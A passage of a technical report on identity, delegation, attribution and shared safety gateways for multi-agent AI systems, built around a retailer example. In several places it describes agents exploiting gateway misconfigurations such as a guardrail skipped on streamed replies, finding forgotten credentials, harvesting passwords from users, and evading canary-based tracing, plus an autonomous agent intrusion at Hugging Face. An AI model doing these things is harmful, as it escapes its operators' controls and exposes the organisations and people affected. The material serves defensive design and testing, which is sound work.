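The refund tool may log the orchestrator but must not consider it when deciding whether to allow the refund. The standard requires the tool to base that decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and calls earlier actors "informational only".

This makes no difference to the lamp, but it matters when the support agent asks the finance agent for a $400 refund. The finance agent is then the current actor and the support agent an earlier one. The payment tool can record that the request began with the support agent, but it can't refuse the payment because the support agent has a $50 limit. Something other than the payment tool must therefore enforce a rule that every agent in the chain needs permission.

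The token service is a good place to set a refund limit. It can limit the support agent's token to refunds of up to $50 when it issues the token, and refuse to raise that limit when the finance agent exchanges the token for its own. The limit is then part of the token's main fields, which the payment tool has to enforce. The standard allows narrower tokens like this but leaves the policy to each organisation.

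Services don't handle the history consistently, which is a practical reason for caution about it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges. A token service could drop the orchestrator from Lena's token without breaking the standard. Their draft proposes such rules.

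An organisation may register one piece of software with its login system and then run several agents on it, so the registration doesn't identify the agent that acted. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), would record the registered software, the authorising principal and the acting agent in separate fields. Neither draft is a standard yet.

Another gap is that token exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the retailer cancels Lena's token when she leaves, the support agent's token may keep working until it expires, and the log would then show refunds on behalf of someone who no longer works there.

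The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, argues that agents should act by delegation instead of impersonating their users. Earlier that year, its lead author, Tobin South, and other colleagues proposed a scheme for "authenticated delegation" that builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logins. In this scheme, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do.

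An investigator could then check whether Lena had agreed to let the support agent act for her, and within what limits, but could not tell whether a hidden instruction had prompted the refund.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure by reading its logs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the first large attempt in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using the Who&When dataset, which covers 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks, and human experts discussed each one over several rounds until they agreed on the cause.

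The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. If the finance agent requests $9,000 and the log doesn't include the table it worked from, nobody can tell whether the table was wrong or the agent misread it.

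Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, with full records of inputs, instructions and tool calls. They then hid parts of the records to measure how much each part helped:

| Records and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records, and the ability to rerun the task with changes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

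In these tests, the methods had access to the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

Reid and colleagues treat the difficulty of identifying the decisive step as a record-keeping problem. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that better records solve only part of it, because methods with complete records still chose the wrong step about 70% of the time. A gateway that automatically halted the agent such a method blamed would halt the wrong one in about a third of cases. Chen and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better.

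Even experts don't always agree. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The answer can also depend on how a cause is defined. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. For the $9,000 payment, that is the coding agent's lost decimal point. Chen and colleagues make an exception when a later agent was explicitly assigned to catch such mistakes, and blame that agent instead. If the retailer had told the finance agent to compare every amount with the original invoice, the coding agent would still be at fault under Who&When's definition, but the finance agent would be at fault under Chen and colleagues'. Both answers are useful because the retailer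 should probably repair both agents, but a company should choose its definition before counting each agent's failures.

Later datasets are larger and have more certain answers. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the successor to Who&When has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they know which agent and step to blame. Some runs still have several acceptable answers, according to *DeFA* (2026).

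*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the points where one agent uses another's work. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeat the mistake. A record of who used whose results would connect all these steps, but it wouldn't show which one introduced the error.

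BLADE first has a model estimate which earlier steps each step relied on. The model then checks the most likely handovers to see whether the recipient used the information faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. Finally, it uses these findings to review the whole run and choose the decisive step, which may be one that it hadn't flagged.

On 1,228 failed runs from five parts of the two Who&When datasets, BLADE identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than asking the same model directly. Using the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Adding the checks of how agents used the information improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four parts where Guo and colleagues tested this.

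These gains are useful, but finding the exact step is still much harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this gap for every method it compares.

### What the protocols' own logs leave out

Agents from different makers need a common protocol to find each other and exchange work, and the software for these protocols keeps logs. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well those logs identify the agent responsible for harm.

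The researchers built 975 pairs of simulated tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair are identical except that in one, a legitimate participant misuses something it controls, such as the description of its own service. The researchers chose the culprit, so they knew which participant was responsible. For each run that ended in harm, they gave a language model either the protocol's own records or a fuller set that also connected events across agents, with the same instructions in each case.

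The score, called F1, combines the share of flagged agents that are guilty with the share of guilty agents that the model flags. If the model flags the only culprit and one innocent agent, the score is 67%.

| Protocol | Protocol's own records | With cross-agent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
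| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

A2A's logs describe individual messages and tasks in detail but don't connect the choice of a participant to its outcome. ANP's logs are good for checking identities and connections but don't show which agent used a result after it arrived. More logging of the same kind would therefore not have helped much.

BCS did best with its own records because a central coordinator handles the messages and records who belongs to each session. This is encouraging for a shared gateway, which occupies a similar position. But when the wrong participant filled a role, BCS's own records scored only 11.1%. They showed that the participant had joined the session, but not how it was chosen or whether anyone had authorised it for that role. At the retailer, a log might likewise show that an agent supplied a payment's approval status, but not why the other agents had consulted that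 agent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an investigator needs a connected record of which agent had authority for the task, who actually received the message, who first relied on it, and what changed as a result. Requests and replies pass through a gateway, so it can record the first two fairly easily. It often can't detect whether an agent relied on a message unless the agent's own software reports this.

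A company would probably score lower than 95.5%, because the researchers designed the fuller records for their own tasks, and each task had a known culprit who had misused one thing. They excluded stolen credentials and groups of agents working together. The comparison between the two sets of records is more reliable than either score, because both used the same runs, model and instructions.

### A record for every action

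Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, proposes a standard record for every action. For the $30 refund, it might look like this:

| Field | Content | For the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | The original principal and every agent since | Lena, orchestrator, support agent |
| Planner | The agent that chose the action | Support agent |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Support agent |
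| Tool | What it called | Refund tool |
| Authority | What everyone in the chain was allowed to do | Refunds up to $50 |
| Rules checked | Each rule and its result | "Amount at most $50": passed |

The agent that plans an action can be different from the agent that executes it. If the orchestrator had decided on the refund and told the support agent to issue it, the orchestrator would be the planner and the support agent the executor. An ordinary log with one agent field would leave one of them out.

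Besanson arranges these records as a tree, in which each agent's actions branch off from the request that started them. With a flat list of the same actions, a reader can no longer tell which action belonged to which job when one request leads to work by several agents and their sub-agents. Besanson calls this *attribution dilution*. It also happens when an orchestrator replaces its sub-agents' records with a summary such as "the refund was approved", so the design requires the orchestrator to keep the originals.

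The record shows which agent called the tool and for whom, which covers two of the three questions about attribution. It is less useful for the third, what caused the action. In the $9,000 payment, an orchestrator might give the invoices to the coding agent and the resulting table to the finance agent, putting the two agents on separate branches of the tree. The payment's record would list the northern unit, the orchestrator and the finance agent, but not the coding agent, whose table contained the error. To trace the error to the coding agent, an investigator would need another field listing the data each action relied on. This kind of link helped greatly in Liu and colleagues' test.

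Besanson also claims that the record prevents anyone from attributing an action to a principal who didn't authorise the chain that led to it. That is true only if the identities in the record are correct. If a cache fault causes the gateway to misidentify the support agent as the finance agent, the record will attribute the support agent's action to the finance agent, even if every field is complete.

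Besanson's evaluation uses a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random starting points, to compare how well different designs enforce spending rules. It doesn't test whether the record helps investigators.

### When the trail leaves the company

A company can require its own agents to use one record format, but not its suppliers' agents. Suppose the retailer's finance agent orders 500 lamps from a supplier's sales agent, and the supplier delivers 5,000. Each company logs its own agent's side of the order, and the two logs may use different identifiers, clocks and names for it. Reid and colleagues call this a *broken attribution chain*.

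If the companies have an agreement, Reid and colleagues recommend identities that each company can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature by each company on the records of its own agents. A company can't later deny having vouched for a record it signed. For example, a supplier that signed a record of an order for 500 lamps can't credibly produce another record of the order for 5,000. The signature doesn't prove, however, that the action took place as described.

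On the open internet there may be no agreement and nobody with the authority to issue identities, so an agent with a bad reputation can return under another name.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) shows why investigators can't easily trace such an agent even when good records exist. The victim sees the agent's messages and network traffic but not which company's model produced them. The model's vendor has logs linked to customer accounts, but it doesn't see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems and can't easily tell which of the many simultaneous sessions is the relevant one.

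Their example is an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew that OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations came together, because Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI.

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two sides with a *canary*, a distinctive signal that the agent will read and pass on to its model:

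1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to one of its messages.
3. The agent sends the reply to its model, so the code appears in the vendor's log.
4. The authorised body gives the vendor the code and a short time window.
5. The vendor searches its log, finds the session and identifies the account.

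Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. A criminal could remove or reword unusual codes before they reach the model, so the researchers use *semantic* canaries, combinations of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. The criminal can remove these too, but the agent then performs worse.

The method works only while the agent is still active and reading, and only if it uses a model that a vendor hosts. It also leads to an account, not necessarily to a person or a single agent. If all the retailer's agents reach their models through one gateway with one vendor account, the search ends at the gateway. If 20 agents use that gateway, the outsider can again assign each only a 5% chance of being responsible. The retailer could then search the gateway's log for the same code, if that log records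 the text of each request and which agent sent it.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary investigations can also trace an agent. Investigators can combine platform records, payments and court orders, as they would for a human suspect. The case for a faster method depends on how many incidents agents might cause.

### Privacy against traceability

Complete traceability reduces privacy for people who have done nothing wrong. If Lena's agent books a courier and presents a token with the full chain, the courier learns which employee made the request and how the retailer organises its agents. Over a year, the courier could build a record of Lena's working days. Her employer could measure how quickly she works using a log intended for investigating accidents.

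One reply is to leave names out of the token. According to Jones and colleagues, a token should contain only the data it needs, and the user can be pseudonymous or anonymous. The courier might see "user-8c41", which only the retailer's token service can connect to Lena. If something goes wrong, the courier reports the pseudonym and the retailer looks it up.

A pseudonym that never changes still lets the courier recognise the same person across bookings. Changing it for each booking prevents this, but then the courier can't tell whether 40 suspicious bookings came from one person or 40 people, which is the splitting problem again. A reasonable compromise is to give each person a different fixed pseudonym for each outside company. The courier can then count bookings per person but can't compare its records with the hotel's to learn more about Lena.

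Recipients may not need the whole chain either. Prasad and colleagues' draft offers six versions of it, ranging from full disclosure to showing only the current actor. The refund tool has little need for the orchestrator's name, since it may not use that name to decide on access.

These measures limit who sees the information but not how much the retailer or its token service collects. Chocron and colleagues go further in one respect, because an agent in their scheme doesn't have to carry its owner's identity at all. Instead, the vendor must keep the text of everybody's conversations, linked to their accounts, at least for a time. It searches this text only when an authorised body has a legitimate reason, and it limits and records the requests so that others can audit them. The scheme avoids constant disclosure to strangers, but it creates a large store of sensitive data at one company, and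 people have to trust that company to search it only for good reasons.

Deleting records sooner would reduce what a thief, a government or a curious manager could find in them, but it would also limit investigations. If the retailer keeps its logs for 90 days and an auditor notices the $9,000 payment after six months, the bank statement will still show the payment to the supplier, but nobody will be able to trace the mistake to the coding agent.

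## Design requirements for a shared safety service

Most of the failures described so far suggest a rule that would have prevented them. Seven rules cover most of what a shared gateway can do about identity, policy and attribution:

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take identity only from verified credentials, never from message text | Ash obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name | Every agent needs its own credential, which somebody has to issue, renew and withdraw |
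| Choose the policy in the service, and let callers only tighten it | Ordinary LiteLLM users could create keys for administrators' commands | Developers have to ask an administrator for every exception |
| Refuse unknown callers, or give them the strictest rules | A failed key check in LiteLLM produced an empty identity, and the request went ahead | A fault in the login system stops honest agents |
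| Separate caches, sessions and counters by full tenant and agent identity | Callers whose tokens began with the same 20 characters shared a cache entry | More lookups and more memory |
| Act with authority that comes with the request | Tymshare's compiler used its own license to overwrite the billing file | Other services have to accept narrow tokens |
| Bind each approval to one action, agent, policy version and expiry time | A payment tool could accept the approval of a $30 refund for one of $450 | Managers have more to approve, and some approvals lapse before use |
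| Keep a log that includes the delegation chain and that agents can't write to | An agent left "south" in a field, so the log blamed the wrong business unit | Storage, a wait before each answer, and less privacy for staff |

Even together, these rules don't stop a correctly identified agent from doing harm within its limits, such as paying a genuine supplier twice.

### Identity and policy

The gateway should read the caller's identity from the credential and ignore any other claim about it. It can do this by replacing the identity fields in each incoming request with values from the credential. The log can keep the original values under a label such as "claimed by the agent". If the finance agent's token is for the northern unit but its request is marked "south", the gateway applies the northern unit's rules, and an operator can tell from the mismatch that the agent has a fault.

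This works only if the credential identifies the unit. The finance agent's own key doesn't, because the agent serves both units, so the agent needs a delegation token for each job. An agent that holds tokens for both units could still present the wrong one. It would be safer for the harness to load one token when a job starts and remove it when the job ends, so that the model never has to choose between tokens.

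Callers sometimes have good reasons to want stricter rules. A developer testing a new version of the support agent might ask for a $20 limit instead of $50. If the gateway always applies the lower of its own limit and the caller's, a request for a $500 limit has no effect. For permissions that aren't numbers, the gateway should allow only what both its own policy and the caller's list allow.

Adding a check can weaken the existing ones. Suppose the retailer blocks and reports any message that contains a card number, because the support agent should never have one. A caller adds a filter that masks card numbers. If the filter runs first, the retailer's check finds nothing, and nobody learns that the agent has been handling customers' card numbers. The gateway should therefore run its own checks on the original request before it runs any the caller added.

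A caller can be unknown because it has no credential, its credential has expired, or its record has been deleted. A recognized agent that can't show whom it is working for is also partly unknown. If the gateway applies the strictest rules in these cases instead of refusing the request, somebody has to write those rules.

### Caches, authority and approvals

LiteLLM fixed its 20-character label by using the whole token. A gateway that builds labels from several names also needs to make sure that different agents get different labels. If it just joins the tenant's name to the agent's, then agent "23" of tenant "shop1" and agent "3" of tenant "shop12" both become "shop123". Putting a separator that can't appear in a name between the two prevents this. The label of a stored decision should also include the principal and the policy version, since a decision made for the northern unit may be wrong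 for the southern unit, or for the northern unit after its policy changes.

Each stored record should also name its owner, so that the gateway can make the kind of check that OpenAI added after ChatGPT's mix-up.

If each agent has its own cache, 20 agents that need the same page of the product catalogue will fetch it 20 times instead of once. The retailer can keep public data in a common cache as long as agents can't change it.

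Acting only with the caller's authority is hard if the payment company gives the retailer only one key. The retailer can give that key to a separate program that accepts only narrow tokens, such as one for a refund of up to $50 on order 7731. This program still has more authority than its callers, as Tymshare's compiler did. But it does only one thing, so unlike a full gateway, it can be small enough for people to examine completely, as Anderson required.

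An approval should include a fingerprint of the exact action, and the payment tool should accept each approval only once. If the approval also includes the policy version, it lapses when the retailer lowers a limit. But correcting a typo in the coding agent's rules could then cancel 40 approved payments in the finance queue.

The gateway could avoid this by tracking the versions of only the rules that applied to the payment. But suppose the retailer then adds a rule against paying suppliers in a certain country. The old rules haven't changed, so the approval still looks valid. The payment tool would have to check the payment against the current rules just before it pays, which Zhou and Zhang's view of authorization requires anyway.

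### The log

Only the gateway should write log entries, although some of their text comes from the agents whose requests they describe. The gateway should copy a fixed list of fields from each request, rather than store the whole request and remove the secrets. Removing secrets fails whenever a programmer forgets a place where they can appear, as happened with LiteLLM's guardrail results.

Linking each log entry to the previous one by a fingerprint reveals most tampering, but Shaw's crash test showed that such a chain still looks valid when its newest entries are missing. To detect this, the gateway could send its latest fingerprint to a separate system every minute. If somebody later cut off the end of the log, that system would hold a fingerprint that matched no entry. Only entries from the last minute or so could be removed undetected.

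### US government guidance

The August article from NIST supports several of these requirements. It recommends a separate identity for every agent, and tokens that are narrow and name their recipient. It also describes newer standards that would make it easier to act with the caller's authority. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent specify details when it requests a token, instead of asking for a broad permission such as "payments". Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the authorization along a chain of people and agents, narrowing it at each handover. AuthZEN gives a gateway a standard way to consult a separate policy engine. In October, Booth and three co-authors followed the article with a set of design tenets for agent identity systems.

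The August article doesn't cover mix-ups inside the gateway, so a company could follow all its advice and still keep every caller's details in one badly labelled cache. It also doesn't specify how a gateway should treat a caller it can't identify.

The article raises a problem with the human approvals in the list above. People who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this by sending a victim login prompts until the victim accepts one. Binding each approval to a single action increases the number of requests. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as a possible remedy. A manager could approve a plan for 60 invoices in one step, and if the plan listed the account and amount for each, the approval would still be bound to exact actions. A plan that said only "pay this month's invoices" would leave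 the accounts and amounts open. The manager would still have to read the detailed plan, and the head of the northern unit approved the mistaken $9,000 payment in such a batch.

The article also warns that an agent can ask its user for a password partway through a task. If the user complies, the agent can log in as that person, and the gateway will receive a genuine credential from the wrong party. So a gateway that identifies callers only by their credentials also needs to stop agents from collecting credentials in conversation.

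All seven requirements assume that the keys used to sign credentials are safe. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Galluzzo and Regenscheid had addressed the draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, to government agencies and cloud providers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, the draft found weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens. KPMG listed steps companies could take before the final version, including inventorying their signing keys and reviewing which recipients their tokens name. KPMG also expected separate guidance for AI agents.

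In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo advised protecting signing keys and destroying those no longer in use. An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce tokens that look legitimate, which makes the attack hard to detect. At the retailer, such an attacker could create a valid credential for the finance agent, and even a gateway that met every requirement in the table would accept it. The gateway should therefore hold only the public keys it needs to check signatures, so that someone who breaks into it can't use it to issue new identities.

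*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies recommend sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Such a list refuses connections by default, but it restricts where an agent may connect and does not check who is calling.

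The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which makes some faults more serious than they look. For example, LiteLLM's gateway skipped a model's guardrails on complete replies but not on streamed ones. An honest caller would only run into this by chance, but an agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a task might discover it and use it.

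The agencies list validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring itself. The distinction matters for a shared service because a monitor can raise every alarm on time and still attribute alarms to the wrong agents.

None of the document's ten technical controls deals with how a gateway should tell agents apart. Its definition of a "control incident" also leaves out many of the failures in this field, so a company that investigated only control incidents would miss them. The term covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that nobody instructed the agent to take. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection, and it would also exclude a case where a support agent makes an ordinary request and receives the finance agent's policy because of a cache fault, since the agent did nothing unusual.

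### Testing with a second caller

A tester can check isolation by comparing two runs. In the first, only the support agent sends requests. In the second, it sends the same requests while the finance agent sends its own. The support agent should get the same answers both times. This is a practical version of non-interference, the property that Rajani and colleagues compared with freedom from confused deputy attacks.

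Some influence between callers is intentional. For example, if both agents draw on one company-wide budget, the finance agent's spending can rightly cause the gateway to refuse the support agent's requests. The tester therefore has to list in advance what the callers are supposed to share, and treat any difference not explained by that list as a fault. It also helps to plant a distinctive phrase in each tenant's data and search for it in the other tenant's answers.

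To check that the gateway applies the right policy to each identity, the tester sends the same request under several identities, ideally one that should get a different answer for each agent. A $30 refund works well because the gateway should pay it for the support agent, refuse it for the coding agent and hold the finance agent's request for approval. A $450 refund is a poor choice because the gateway should refuse it for both the support agent and the coding agent.

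Suppose the retailer's gateway has LiteLLM's old cache fault, so that the second caller receives the first caller's identity. The tester connects the gateway to a dummy payment tool, sends the $30 refund from two agents in turn, and empties the cache before trying the next pair:

| First caller | Second caller | Right answer for the second | Answer with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Support | Pay | Hold |
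| Finance | Coding | Refuse | Hold |
| Support | Finance | Hold | Pay |
| Support | Coding | Refuse | Pay |
| Coding | Finance | Hold | Refuse |
| Coding | Support | Pay | Refuse |

The fault appears in all six call orders. With a $450 refund, the two orders without the finance agent would have looked correct. The most dangerous orders are those in which the support agent calls first, because the gateway then pays money it should have held or refused.

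The tester should repeat the exercise, adding to each request a sentence that claims to come from the finance agent. The answers shouldn't change. The tester should also check the log, since a gateway can apply the right policy and still record the wrong name.

This method can't distinguish the German and French support copies because they have the same rules. To test them, the tester could set each copy's allowance to three refunds an hour, let the German copy make three, and check that the French copy can still make one.

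The next test covers requests without a valid identity. The tester first sends a normal request to confirm that the refund succeeds, because otherwise a refusal might only mean that the payment tool is down. The tester then repeats the request with no token, with an expired token, with a made-up token whose first 20 characters are right, and with a valid token that names no principal. The gateway should refuse all four or apply the rules written for unknown callers. Since LiteLLM's guardrails have failed on some paths and worked on others, the tester should repeat these four requests for streamed replies, complete replies, realtime sessions and tool calls. Software can send the resulting 16 requests after every update.

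Testers need many requests to find a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a tester needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The test also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault. A test that never cancelled a request would have missed ChatGPT's connection fault, however many requests it included.

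NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat such controls before an organisation relies on them. An AI tester could try combinations that no script includes, but the agencies would use one only where its stray actions can't harm critical systems. The dummy payment tool is therefore useful here too.

### One service or several

Suppose the northern and southern units each have their own finance agent, and a supplier sends the same $8,000 invoice to both. If each unit also has its own gateway, each gateway receives one genuine invoice within the limit. A shared gateway receives both and can detect that the retailer is about to pay twice. More generally, Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that a check on any single agent may miss.

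But somebody has to write the rule that compares the two invoices, and the requirement to separate each tenant's data makes the comparison harder. One solution is a separate program that reads a copy of the log and looks for patterns across tenants. It can raise an alarm but can't change anyone's identity, rules or data.

Separate gateways limit how far a fault can spread. Suppose there are ten departments, and any gateway has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. With ten separate gateways, at least one department has a fault in about 40% of years, but all ten almost never do. With one shared gateway, all ten departments have a fault together in 5% of years. Both designs average half a department affected per year, but the shared fault is probably worse because no department is left to take over the others' work.

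That calculation treats the faults as independent, which they aren't if the ten gateways run the same software. All ten would have had LiteLLM's empty identity fault at once, and each would have needed its own update. But if the northern and southern units have separate caches, a cache fault can't mix up one unit's callers with the other's. Separate gateways therefore protect well against mix-ups between tenants but poorly against flaws that let outsiders in. Running one gateway may also free enough staff time to maintain it better, which would lower the 5%.

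Whether to share a gateway can depend on who owns the systems that use it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that a single organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules. If the retailer shared a gateway with its suppliers, neither side could repair a rule that affected everybody without the other's agreement. Separate gateways are safer in that case unless the companies have agreed in advance who may do what.

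### Pooled, partitioned and separate designs

Cloud software that serves many customers faces the same choice, and its designers have intermediate options:

| Design | What tenants share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The program and the database | A tenant label on every record |
| Partitioned | The program | A database, cache and encryption key for each tenant |
| Separate | Perhaps only the login service and the source of updates | A whole copy of the service for each tenant |

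A pooled service is the cheapest to run, but every query has to include the right tenant label. Many databases can enforce this. The program sets the tenant for each connection, and the database returns only that tenant's records. If a programmer forgets the label, the query returns nothing instead of everybody's data. But if the program returns a connection to the pool without clearing the setting, the next request may run as the previous tenant. The result looks much like the fault in ChatGPT, even though the database is working correctly.

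In a partitioned service, a mistake is more likely to produce an error than to expose another unit's data. If the program fetches the southern unit's record during a northern request, the northern unit's encryption key can't decrypt it. Partitioning doesn't help if the gateway has misidentified the caller, because it will then pick the wrong database and the key that decrypts it.

Separate copies of the safety service remove most of these paths but require more machines and more updates. The copies can still fail together if they depend on one login service, as the flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID showed.

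The retailer could use different designs for different agents. Its support copies, which can pay at most $50 at a time, could share a gateway, while the finance agent, whose limit is $10,000, could have its own. A common reader of both gateways' logs could still look for patterns across agents, but it would often find the duplicate invoice only after the retailer had paid it. To prevent the payment, the finance gateway would have to wait for the reader's answer, and a fault in the reader could then stop payments in every unit.

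### When refusal is the default

A gateway that refuses whenever it is unsure will sometimes stop safe work. A component that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the gateway also needs an identity server, a policy store and a log, each equally reliable and failing at different times, every agent stops for about 35 hours a year.

If the service lets requests through when the policy store is unavailable, they go unchecked for 35 hours a year. An attacker may be able to choose which hours, because anyone who can overload the store can switch off the rules just before requesting a payment. If the service refuses requests by default, that attacker can still cause an outage, but an outage is usually less harmful and much easier to notice.

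The retailer can reduce the outages by treating low-risk actions differently from high-risk ones. If the policy store fails, the gateway could use a saved copy of the rules for 15 minutes for questions about the catalogue, but refuse payments immediately. The saved copy might be out of date, but an old catalogue rule can do little damage.

Automated checks take milliseconds, but waiting for people takes much longer. If a manager needs 20 minutes to approve a refund, the customer may have left the chat by then.

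Over time, the pressure to add exceptions may do more harm than either. If agents make 10,000 legitimate requests a day and the gateway wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, staff have 50 refusals to sort out. At five minutes each, that takes more than four hours a day. An administrator can end the complaints with one broad exception, such as letting every agent in customer service skip a check. Nobody complains that an exception is too broad, so it tends to stay. Similarly, NIST says consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure way is also the easy way.

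An administrator should therefore be able to add a narrow exception as quickly as a broad one. A narrow exception could cover one agent and one action, name the person responsible, and expire after a week unless that person renews it. Before enforcing a new rule, the retailer can also run it for a few days only to record what it would have refused. This reveals many false refusals before they annoy anybody, though the rule protects nothing during the trial.

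Many organisations also keep an emergency credential that bypasses the checks, for use when the gateway has failed. Agents must not be able to read it. NIST warns that even tightly restricted agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, and an emergency credential in a shared configuration file would give such an agent all the access the gateway was meant to withhold.
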